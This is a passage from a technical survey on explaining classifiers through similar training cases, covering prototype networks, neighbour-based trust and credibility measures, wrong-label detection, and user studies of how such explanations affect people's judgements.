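Dong and colleagues infer that ear shape matters to the network because a cat picture's ten nearest neighbours all show triangular ears. But most cats have triangular ears, so ten cats chosen at random would probably support the same conclusion. Testing whether the ears matter would require changing them in the picture and seeing whether the neighbours change. Dong and colleagues leave measuring what makes two pictures neighbours to future work, and Card and colleagues concede that it is still hard to explain why their model gives a training case a particular weight.

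The problem of the two spam filters therefore remains even when the classifier decides by neighbours. If one network represents an email only by whether it contains "invoice", and another only by whether it contains "payment", an email with both words gets the same neighbours and the same vote from each. Both explanations are completely faithful to that vote, but neither shows which word the network used.

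A compact representation can make this worse. In the main comparison by Card and colleagues, the representation has one number per class. A film review therefore gets two numbers, and two reviews can be neighbours while having little in common except how positive they seem. Su and colleagues found that fitting the wrappers directly to the representations of larger language models, such as Llama 3, could greatly reduce accuracy. They therefore fitted a logistic regression first and used its output as the new representation. With two classes, that output is a single number, so the "nearest" statements are those with the most similar scores, and searching for them adds little to the score itself.

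### Parts that look alike to the network

Prototype networks compare parts of images in order to be more specific. The best known is ProtoPNet. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes, it learns a set of prototypes, each corresponding to a patch of a training image. For a new image, it finds the patch closest to each prototype in a hidden layer, converts the distances into similarity scores, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. An explanation might show that a bird's head resembles one in the training data.

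Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether such patches also look similar to people in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. In one experiment, they changed the pixels of correctly classified bird photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change people can't see. The network still classified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a head to a bird's stomach with a very high similarity score.

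Their second experiment involved no deliberate attack. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files. The trained network gave high similarity scores to compressed test photographs of these species and much lower scores to the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same. Its accuracy fell too. The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression, but a reader who saw the matching patches would think it was comparing feathers and beaks. Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a call for caution. They also found that adversarial training and data augmentation made the matches more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

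Some problems arise without any tampering or compression. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) gives examples of prototypes that point to irrelevant background. The usual display draws a rectangle around the active region, and the rectangle can include part of the bird even when the network responded only to the background. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers how someone with full access to a prototype network can deliberately make its prototypes uninformative.

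### From neighbours to features

Even when distances are measured in the original features, a list of neighbours may not help much. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that calling nearest-neighbour classifiers self-explanatory is too simple, because a reader can't tell which features mattered when each case has hundreds or thousands of them. They study two alternatives. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different class, preferably as close as possible to the original.

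In their example, a classifier that uses the single nearest neighbour labels a handwritten digit as a 4. The neighbour is another 4, which does little to explain why the digit isn't a 9. The closest counterfactual changes 13 of the 784 pixels and turns the digit into a 9, and those pixels lie where the shapes of the two digits differ.

Such explanations can be hard to compute. For naive Bayes, comparing weights quickly gives the smallest sufficient reason. For a neighbour vote, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard for every distance they consider, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Finding the closest counterfactual is feasible with Euclidean distance and a small fixed k, but NP-hard when all features are yes-or-no. In practice, with k = 1, their programs could handle hundreds of features and about a thousand training cases in under two minutes.

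A cheaper approach is to divide the decision among the features. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, start from the fact that a vote of five goes to whichever class has the closer third-nearest case, because that class is the first to collect three votes. If p is that case in the positive class and n is its counterpart in the negative class, the prediction is the sign of

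‖x − n‖² − ‖x − p‖² = Σ [(xᵢ − nᵢ)² − (xᵢ − pᵢ)²]

and each term on the right belongs to one feature. Take a vote of one, with the query at (0, 0), a positive case at (1, 0) and a negative case at (0, 2). The first feature contributes −1 and the second contributes 4, so the positive class wins by 3 because of the second feature. The full method also spreads the credit over several neighbours near the decisive ones, and takes about as much computing as two predictions. When Bley and colleagues removed features in order of importance, their method identified the ones that affected the prediction more accurately than general-purpose methods did.

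This works well if the features are quantities like income and age. In a wrapper box, the vote uses hidden numerical features with no obvious meaning. One can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed, but connecting them to words or pixels still requires explaining the neural network.

### Replace the model or explain it?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Su and colleagues cite, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The accuracy figures support part of this argument. An organisation that intends to justify its decisions by similar cases can often use those cases to make the decisions and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy or less, so it has little excuse for showing neighbours that played no part in the prediction. These results come mostly from fairly small networks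 and standard benchmarks, though. The wrappers on larger language models easily beat the same models given no training examples, but the wrappers had learned from thousands of labelled statements, so that comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by replacing a well-trained large model.

It is less clear that a neighbour vote on a neural representation is what Rudin's argument requires. The last layer of an ordinary network is usually a logistic regression on the same representation, and one can write out that calculation just as fully. The vote has the advantage of using cases a person can read, but it leaves just as much of the network unexplained. It also requires an organisation to keep its training data and show them to people, which may not be possible with medical or financial records.

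Replacing the model also doesn't explain decisions the old one has already made. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) instead breaks down an ordinary network's learned representations into contributions from training cases and establishes when this reading is consistent with the network's own decision. When it is, one might get a case-based account without replacing the network.

The case for replacement is strongest when the original features are meaningful to people. For example, a vote among similar defendants in the reoffending data needs no neural network, and both the vote and the measure of similarity can be open to inspection.

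## What does it mean when the similar cases carry a different label?

A vote among identical defendants always agrees with the majority of them, but a logistic regression need not. For 16% of their test data, Dodge and colleagues found that fewer than half of the training cases with the same five features had the label that the classifier predicted. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which is little support for either class. (The two groups overlap.)

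The explanations can look odd as a result. *We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) gives an example in which the program predicts that a defendant is likely to reoffend, and its explanation is that 2 of the 8 matching people in the training set reoffended (25%).

### Self-refutation or warning?

Dodge and Burnett call such explanations self-refuting, and Dodge later used them to argue against case-based explanation, along with the complaint that users dislike it. They argue that the text suggests the classifier bases its predictions on similar cases. If it did, two out of eight would have led to the opposite prediction. The contradiction arises because the classifier doesn't use the neighbours that the explanation relies on.

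This is right about the process, but it applies just as much when the cases agree, although the problem is then harder to see. Iliana's ten doubles, most of whom reoffended as predicted, were no more involved in producing the prediction than these eight were.

A low percentage is useful as evidence about the outcome, however, because it suggests that the prediction may be wrong. Dodge and colleagues expected low percentages to reveal which defendants were close to the decision boundary. When a nearest-neighbour method makes mistakes, *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends examining the neighbours with the wrong label, since they often suggest a better choice of features or distance. Dodge and Burnett also think people should investigate the cause of a contradiction, but gather more evidence when the percentage is near 50%.

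The warning is more serious when there are more similar cases. If 55% of people with the defendant's profile reoffend in the long run, "will reoffend" is the better prediction, but there is still a 9% chance that two or fewer of eight would reoffend. The regression draws on all 4,222 training cases, so it could easily be the better guide. If 20 of 80 had reoffended, which is also 25%, the chance of a count that low would be less than one in a million. The regression would then almost certainly be wrong about this profile, which can happen because its twelve numbers can't fit 200 profiles separately.

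### Finding the cause

Apart from small numbers, a disagreement may be due to a wrong label, a nearby decision boundary, an unsuitable distance measure or a model error. Running the classifier on the disagreeing training case helps to distinguish these causes. Suppose a filter flags an email as spam, but the nearest training email has the label "other".

If the filter lets the training email through, the decision boundary lies between the two emails. One can then check whether the new email's probability of spam is close to one half, and whether small edits change the prediction. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) measures something similar by running the classifier on all of an input's neighbours and counting how many get the same decision as the input. This measure uses the classifier's decisions instead of the labels, so it describes the classifier's own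 boundary.

If the filter flags the training email as well, its prediction contradicts the label, and someone should read the email to see which is right. This check can miss a wrong label, because a model that has memorised the label will predict it.

One can test the distance measure by repeating the search in the classifier's own representation, where the nearest case may have a different label. If the disagreement disappears, the prediction could still be wrong. Late layers tend to put an input among cases of the class the network predicts, and can do so even when the prediction is wrong, as Yadav and Chaudhuri's results illustrate.

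To show that the model is wrong, one needs the correct answer for the input or for others like it. For a defendant, one could look at people with the same profile in the test data, although there are only about five per profile on average.

Sometimes none of these causes applies. Five features don't determine whether someone will reoffend, so Iliana's ten doubles can have different outcomes even though their distance from her is zero. Four of them did not reoffend, but their labels may all be correct and the prediction is still reasonable.

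### Explanations that cannot disagree

Dodge lists three ways to choose neighbours: take every case within a fixed distance, take the k nearest cases whatever their labels, or take the k nearest cases with a particular label. In the third method, if the chosen label is the predicted class, every case in the explanation will match the prediction, even if many closer cases have other labels.

Dodge and Burnett illustrate this with a deliberately bad template. The original text says that 80 people matched the defendant and 20 of them reoffended. The bad version says only that the training set contained 20 matching people "who also reoffended". This is true and sounds like support for the prediction, but it leaves out the 60 who didn't reoffend.

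A well-known example of explanation by neighbours has this limitation. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented the mistake as evidence of racial bias. The ten nearest training images *in the predicted class* showed seven black and three white basketball players, with a ball in the air that resembled the football. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the ball contributed to the mistake. But most pictures of basketball players probably include a ball, and the display can't show whether images from other classes were closer.

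They also cropped the football out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". This is better evidence because it is an intervention, although cropping removes more than the ball. The neighbours also changed, to white tennis players on grass, but they had to change because the search had moved to a different class.

### Counting disagreement in every layer

The method that Papernot and McDaniel introduced in the same paper does count neighbours of all classes. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, or DkNN, replaces the last step of a trained network as follows:

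1. In every layer, find the 75 training cases whose representations are closest to the input's.
2. For each class j, count the neighbours in all layers whose label is not j. Call this number α(x, j).
3. Do the same for several hundred held-out cases, using their correct labels.
4. For each class, calculate the share of held-out cases whose count is at least as high as α(x, j).
5. Predict the class with the largest share. This share is the prediction's credibility.

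With four layers there would be 300 neighbours. Suppose 60 of them disagree with the label "3", and 15% of held-out cases have 60 or more neighbours that disagree with their correct label. If the corresponding percentage is lower for every other digit, the method predicts "3" with a credibility of 15%, which means this much disagreement is unusual for a correct label.

DkNN was about as accurate as the original network on handwritten digits (99.1% against 99.2%), house numbers (90.9% against 90.6%) and traffic signs (93.6% against 93.4%). Papernot and McDaniel also gave the digit classifier images of letters, for which no answer is correct. DkNN's average credibility was 6%, while the original network's average confidence was 33%. When they gave the house-number classifier photographs of animals and vehicles, average credibility was 15% and average confidence was 52%.

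Credibility and confidence are not directly comparable. Credibility should average at least about 50% on ordinary inputs because of how it is calculated, whereas a good network's confidence is usually close to 100%. Both were therefore far below their usual levels on the strange inputs, and the averages alone don't show which measure detects such inputs better.

Disagreement between layers also helps with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the early layers, the neighbours of these inputs often still belong to the original class. On digits altered by one standard attack, the network was right 0.7% of the time and DkNN was right 94.4% of the time. Against another attack, DkNN was right only 16.8% of the time. An attacker who knows about the neighbour search can also target the first layer's representation. This caused DkNN to misclassify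 20% of digits and 70% of house numbers, though many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances instead of counts. Their trust score for a prediction is

(distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest training case, after discarding the cases in the sparsest regions. Suppose the closest training cases are A, at distance 1 from the query, and B, at distance 2, and the two have different labels. The score is 2 if the classifier predicts A's class and 0.5 if it predicts B's. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one.

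The trust score separated right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on five tabular data sets, with three kinds of classifier. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, with distances measured in the network's last layers, the trust score gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the result for a data set with 100 classes essentially negative. This may be because these layers contain much the same information as the network's confidence.

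Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. If 60% of people with a certain profile reoffend, even the best classifier will be wrong about 40% of them. The score also often can't be calculated for the reoffending data, because defendants like Iliana have exact matches in both classes, so both distances are zero.

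The more recent *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) finds an input's nearest neighbours in every class and combines their similarity to the input with the classifier's output to judge whether to trust the prediction.

### From neighbours to words and patterns

A count of disagreeing neighbours doesn't show which features are responsible. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, address this by deleting one word at a time and measuring the effect on the neighbours:

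importance of a word = conformity(text) − conformity(text without the word)

Conformity is the share of neighbours, across all layers, that belong to the predicted class. If deleting "charismatic" from a film review lowers this share from 90% to 60%, the word's importance is 0.3. Wallace and colleagues, unlike Papernot and McDaniel, label the training cases with the network's own predictions. Conformity therefore measures agreement among those predictions and does not detect wrong labels in the training data.

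They compared this with two standard methods that measure each word's effect on the network's confidence, one by deleting the word and the other by using gradients. For film reviews averaging 20 words, their method highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 for deletion and 5.3 for gradients. They also took 66 positive reviews containing "great", replaced that word with one like "wonderful", and put "terribly" in front of it. The standard methods nearly always ranked "terribly" as the most negative word, with average ranks of 1.7 for deletion and 1.1 for gradients. The neighbour method gave it an average rank of 7.9.

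Wallace and colleagues consider their results better because the results fit how people read the sentences, but this tests plausibility. The deletions are real interventions, but they test a classifier that decides by neighbours rather than the original network. If deleting "terribly" does change the original network's confidence, then the standard methods describe that network correctly, and a display that omits the word describes a different classifier.

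The method was more useful for finding patterns that a model shouldn't rely on. Wallace and colleagues applied it to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three answers as e-SNLI (implication, contradiction or neither). Earlier research had found that some words tend to appear with certain answers whatever the first sentence says. "Nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction.

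Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, looked for such patterns by reading the neighbours of misclassified pairs. They trained BERT on 1,666 SNLI pairs. In one pair it classified, one sentence described a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air, and the other said that a man's feet aren't touching the ground. BERT wrongly labelled the pair a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions and all mentioned colours, which suggested that BERT associated colour words with contradiction.

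Four neighbours are weak evidence, since many sentences in the data may mention colours. Rajani and colleagues therefore checked with LIME and found that the colour words did push BERT towards contradiction. BERT got the pair right after training on extra pairs, which people had written by editing existing ones to change the answer. But the extra pairs also led BERT to associate "not" with contradiction, which the neighbours of another misclassified pair suggested and LIME confirmed. BERT's accuracy on implications containing a negation fell by 10%.

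### Finding wrong labels

Rajani and colleagues also used disagreement to find labelling errors. They deliberately changed 10% of the 1,666 training labels. When BERT's prediction for a validation pair differed from the label of the nearest training pair, they marked that training pair as suspect. About 84% of the marked pairs had wrong labels, and the method found 73% of all the wrong labels. Someone checking the pairs with the highest training loss first would have to go through about 65% of the data to find as many.

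Newer results show that neighbours can become much less useful as training continues. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on data with known errors, including three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10. In one test, they counted an image's label as wrong if most of its ten nearest neighbours in the network's representation had a different label. The table gives the percentage of labels counted as wrong by this vote and by their own method, the label-swap audit.

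| Labels | Truly wrong | Neighbours, after 2 passes through the data | Neighbours, after 40 passes | Label-swap, after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best human set | 8.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, middle human set | 16.5 | 17.6 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human set | 39.4 | 45.0 | 9.0 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4 | 84.9 | 25.0 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3 | 50.8 | 4.0 | 19.2 |

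After two passes, the neighbours give a fair estimate unless wrong labels are very common. After 40, the network has memorised nearly all the wrong labels. If a cat picture is labelled "dog", training has by then moved its representation close to those of real dogs, so its neighbours' labels match the wrong one. The method of Rajani and colleagues probably worked because BERT had not yet memorised the labels they changed.

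The label-swap audit uses gradients instead. When the network memorises a label, the factor 1 − p shrinks the example's gradient. Yu and colleagues removed the same factor to trace well-learned facts. Li and colleagues cancel it by taking the absolute value of each number in the gradient and dividing by the total, which leaves a pattern showing where the example would change the network. The pattern for a cat labelled "dog" doesn't match the average pattern of the dogs. The audit finds the other class that the pattern matches best, recalculates the gradient with that class as the label, and marks the original label as wrong if the new one fits better.

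Across 22 combinations of network and image labels, the audit ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one 95% of the time, compared with 84% for ranking by loss and 73% for the neighbour vote. On text, the audit's figure was only 72%, though the alternatives did little better than chance. The audit also misses many mistakes between similar classes. Even so, removing the labels it marked and retraining improved accuracy in all 22 image settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

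*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) uses the network's representation, removes noise from it, and fits a statistical model to find cases that don't belong with their labelled class. It reports that this method finds more of the wrong labels than confident learning, an established method based on predicted probabilities.

Removing suspected mislabelled cases can also make a model worse. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied 870,514 apps labelled by whether they later disappeared from the store. The labels are meant to indicate violations of store policy, but some developers withdraw their own apps, and some violations go unnoticed. For about 27% of the apps, most of the five nearest neighbours had the opposite label. Removing these apps from the training data slightly reduced how often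 the model ranked a random app that had disappeared above a random one that had not, from 79.1% to 78.5%.

A model trained only on the suspect apps did so just 36% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic errors in the labels, but note that it can't confirm any particular error. The result would be much the same if every label were correct, though, because they had selected apps whose labels were the opposite of what is usual for their features. In the reoffending data, the same rule would pick out Iliana's four doubles who didn't reoffend. Deleting them would leave a data set in which everyone with that profile reoffends. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are different because each has a correct class that a person can usually see.

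Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also compared the labels with results from two malware scanners. Among removed apps that the scanners rated as risky, suspects were less common than expected, at 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest criterion. This would be expected if some suspects have misleading labels, but it could also be because apps that scanners flag as malicious are more typical of removed apps and so have more neighbours with the same label.

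## What do people learn from these explanations?

A neighbour with the wrong label is a useful warning only if people notice it and draw the right conclusion. Researchers have studied such explanations by asking people how fair or convincing they find a decision, testing whether they can predict what a model will do, and checking whether their own decisions improve. These measures can give different results, because an explanation that makes a model more convincing can make people's decisions worse if it stops them from catching the model's mistakes.

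### Judging whether a decision is fair

Binns and colleagues, who devised the four explanation templates, first interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Each participant read 15 invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion, and thought aloud while rating the decision. Many objected to using statistics about groups to judge a person. One called the figures "just random stats, not reasons for why you'd make a decision". Another wondered what a customer was supposed to do with the information that 1.5% of women have had their bank accounts frozen. Participants raised a similar objection to explanations that cited a similar case. One pointed out that an earlier employee's poor performance after a promotion doesn't mean the next candidate will do badly too.

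Two online studies measured the effect of explanation style. In the larger one, Binns and colleagues divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 cases, either with explanations in a single style or with none. Style significantly affected only two ratings: the fairness of the process in loan cases (p = 0.046) and the appropriateness of the factors considered (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if style had no effect.

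In the other study, 65 people saw applicants whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each of which explained its decision in a different style. Here, style affected how people rated the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations consistently scored lower than sensitivity explanations, which list the changes that would have reversed the decision, and sometimes lower than the other styles.

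Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see only one style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each case. They also point out that seeing one style and seeing several both happen in real life, since some people apply to several lenders. But someone with a single refusal letter has nothing to compare it with, so the larger study is the better guide for that person.

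Dodge and colleagues used explanations of a real classifier, the logistic regression that predicts reoffending. They recruited 160 American online workers and assigned each to one of the four explanation styles and to a classifier trained on either the raw data or data altered to reduce racial bias. For each of six defendants, participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's prediction with its explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction. For two of the six, the classifier's prediction would flip if the defendant's race were different.

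Participants rated the debiased classifier as fairer (p = 0.03) and the race-dependent predictions as much less fair (p < 0.001). The differences between explanation styles were less clear. After adjusting for participants' attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race, Dodge and colleagues found that case-based explanations scored lower than input-influence explanations (p = 0.06) and frequency explanations (p = 0.08). They call these results marginally significant. Four styles make six pairs to compare, so one or two p-values this small wouldn't be very surprising even if people rated all the styles alike.

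In their comments, participants drew different conclusions from the percentages. One found the share of people with more than ten prior convictions who reoffended "staggering" and thought it justified the prediction. Another thought the percentages were too low to be conclusive. A third suspected that the data were biased because the share of African Americans who did not reoffend looked too small. Almost everyone who questioned the data had seen a frequency or case-based explanation, the two styles that describe the data.

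A low fairness rating can also be a sensible response to a case-based explanation. One participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom just over half had reoffended, and those figures are weak support for the prediction. Case-based explanations also seemed to make people distinguish race-dependent predictions from others more sharply than input-influence explanations did, although this result was again marginal (p = 0.07). The case-based text contains no statement that race made a difference, so participants were probably reacting to the weak support it tends to show for predictions near the decision boundary.

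### Do people dislike similar cases?

Dodge later cited both sets of results as evidence that users "seem to dislike" case-based explanation, and described the style as the worst of the four in each. The results support a weaker claim. When people can compare styles, they tend to find case-based explanations less fair, particularly when compared with sensitivity explanations. When they see only one style, the difference is small or absent. Dodge concedes that there is little evidence either way and quotes Keane and Kenny, who surveyed 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

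Finding a decision unfair is also different from disliking its explanation, and people can react quite differently when the decision has less to do with justice. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to assess a program that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program decides by the most similar case, so its explanations are faithful. Participants, mostly people with a background in science or technology, rated 12 explanations on a five-point scale for how good and how convincing they were, and for how far they would trust the program in future. Average ratings were above the midpoint for every version. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on the same subject by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, in which people found predictions more convincing with a similar case than with a rule.

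The two kinds of study aren't directly comparable. A plausible reading is that people accept data about other drinkers as evidence of someone's blood alcohol level, but resent it when a lender or a court judges someone by what strangers did.

Gates and colleagues compared four displays. One showed only the most similar case, one added a table of similarities and differences, one added the same kind of list as text, and the fourth added the most similar case from the opposite class. Average ratings for the fourth display were lower than for the one with the table, by about 0.4 points for goodness and convincingness and 0.3 for trust, although the researchers had expected the opposite case to help people see how far the first one applied.

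Lower trust is a drawback only if the program's accuracy justified more trust. Gates and colleagues chose cases so that about half the predictions were wrong, and didn't tell participants which. A display that made people more doubtful may therefore have been the most useful of the four. Whether a prediction was correct affected the ratings, and the results suggest that wrong predictions were rated lower. But participants never had to decide for themselves whether a drinker was over the limit, so the study can't show which display would have led to the best decisions.

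### Understanding the model and following bad advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested understanding and behaviour directly. Their participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice from a fictional system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, alcohol and hours of sleep. Some participants saw rules that stated the threshold at which the advice would change. Others saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and a similar one in which the opposite advice had. A control group saw no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the experiments test what a well-chosen example can do rather than what any particular program would retrieve.

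The first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. After seeing 18 situations with the system's advice, participants saw 30 new ones without it and had to predict what the system would advise and which factor would determine that advice. Van der Waa and colleagues report that rules improved understanding slightly but examples did not. They had expected this, because a rule gives the decision boundary, whereas someone who sees an example on each side still has to guess where the boundary lies between them.

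The second experiment, with 45 new participants, used a system with some wrong thresholds. For example, it recommended extra insulin for hot weather only above 31 °C, when the correct threshold was 26 °C. The system's advice was wrong in six of the 18 practice situations, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions while they could see the advice and explanations. Both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to more correct decisions than no explanation.

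Dodge rightly counts this as a further negative result for case-based explanation, but it counts against rules almost as much. If anything, people found the examples too convincing, so the result doesn't show that they dislike examples. An example in which the same advice worked before makes the advice look reliable, even when it is wrong.

Neighbours had the opposite effect in a study at MIT. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, asked 11 doctors and 3 medical students to classify single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three irregular types. A neural network assisted them. It was right about 98% of the time overall but only about 70% of the time on the two rarest types. Each participant used three displays:

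- The baseline gave the predicted type and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most according to LIME.
- The neighbour display showed the 50 training heartbeats closest to the input in the network's last hidden layer. It drew their curves on top of one another and counted how many belonged to each type. The most common type served as the prediction.
- The third display added an editor with which participants could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and see how its neighbours changed.

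For each display, the prediction was wrong for four of the 12 heartbeats. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction.

| Prediction | Baseline | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the baseline, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. At least once, seven participants leaned towards the right answer, saw the wrong prediction, and then persuaded themselves that the prediction was right. With neighbours, participants accepted about one fewer of the four wrong predictions on average. They often asked for more information about the patient instead of naming another type, so the study shows that they relied less on wrong predictions, not that they made more correct diagnoses. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 14 participants,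 with large differences between them.

The examples may also not account for all of the benefit. The neighbour display shows how many neighbours belong to each type, so a doctor can see when the evidence is divided. In van der Waa's experiment, the explanation always included a case in which the advice had worked, even when the advice was doubtful. But the doctors did more than count labels. For one heartbeat, most neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and the input did not. The participant rejected the prediction and chose the correct irregular type.

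The participant could overrule the majority because they knew what a P-wave means. Someone who didn't would have had little reason to. Even the doctors could misread poor neighbours. When the neighbours looked unlike the input, the doctors didn't consider that the training data might contain too few heartbeats of that type.

### Showing the rival classes

People without special training can often judge for themselves how similar two photographs are. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people classify images with an AI's assistance. Heatmaps highlight the regions of an image that matter to a classifier. On ImageNet photographs, they were no more effective than showing the nearest training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did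 worse than the AI alone. The scores researchers usually use to evaluate heatmaps without users also poorly predicted how well people did with them.

If all the neighbours come from the predicted class, they can't provide evidence for another class. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the nearest training images from each of the classes that the classifier ranks as most probable. A user identifying a bird can then compare the photograph with several candidate species. In a study with lay users, this reduced over-reliance on the AI and led to more accurate decisions than showing examples from the top class alone.

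A second neural network also made this comparison, scoring how well the input matched each neighbour. Weighting the classifier's confidence by these scores improved accuracy on birds, cars and dogs without changing the classifier. The neighbours therefore contain information about the right answer that the classifier had not fully used, which may be why they help people as well.

Neighbours from rival classes improved decisions about images, but participants in the pub study rated explanations less convincing when they included a case from a rival class. The tasks and participants differ, so the two findings may not have the same cause. Still, designers who choose the display with the highest ratings could easily choose one that hides the strongest evidence against a prediction.

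### Adjusting the examples

Similar cases are harder to use when they differ from the input in several features. House appraisers deal with this by adjusting the price of a comparable house for each difference. In *Comparables XAI* (February 2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations. Their method explains models that predict a number, such as a price, but they suggest it could also explain a classifier by treating the probability of a class as the number.

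The program starts from a real case and changes it step by step until its features match the input, using the model to estimate how each step changes the value. The table shows these steps for one comparable house from the paper's illustration.

| Step | Change | Effect | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | | | $600,000 |
| Living area | 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
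| Condition | grade 3 to grade 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown | 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancies.) A second comparable house has an actual price of $710,000 and an adjusted price of $662,300. The program averages the two adjusted prices, giving more weight to the more similar house, to get an estimate of $620,200.

A simpler version fits a straight-line approximation to the model around each comparable house and adjusts for all the differences at once. The adjustment can be badly wrong if the house is very different from the input. The step-by-step version, called a trace, uses a series of straight segments, so it can bend where the model's predictions do. The program trains these segments to match the model's predictions along the way, but it also favours simple traces, in which each step changes few features, each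 feature changes only once, values don't go up and then down again, and the steps are about equally large.

Simplifying the explanations makes them less faithful to the model. In the illustration, the model predicts $554,400 for the first comparable house and $504,600 for the input, a difference of −$49,800, but the steps add up to only −$29,300. For the second house, the model's difference is −$125,400 and the steps add up to −$47,700. The adjustments are therefore at best a rough guide to this model. The trace also adds $44,800 to a house's price for being 0.05 miles closer to downtown, which is hard to believe, and a reader can't tell whether the error comes from the model or the trace.

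In tests without users, traces came closer than the alternatives to both the model's predictions and actual prices. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person used one of four displays: unadjusted cases, cases with a linear regression fitted to them, cases with straight-line adjustments, or cases with traces. Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

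People shown traces had smaller errors (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008) than people shown the other displays. The regression and the straight-line adjustments were no better than unadjusted cases. Two comparable cases were better than one, but errors rose again when a fourth was added. Participants rated no display significantly more helpful than the others, so they seem not to have noticed which one helped them most.

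The improvement doesn't show that participants understood the model, because they were asked to estimate true prices and salaries, not the model's output. They may simply have had a better number to copy. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the program's estimate. Another came to trust the adjusted prices after a few cases and stopped looking at the steps. The estimate also isn't the model's own prediction, since it starts from actual prices. In the illustration, it is $115,600 higher than the model's prediction for the house.

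Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked the traces because they too change one feature at a time in their own work. One warned that the houses in the intermediate steps never existed and have no market price, so building each adjustment on the last could add uncertainty.

### Deciding better without understanding the model

A person who receives advice on a yes-or-no question has to decide when to accept it. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts a share *a* of its correct predictions and a share *b* of its wrong ones. The person's accuracy is

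0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − b)

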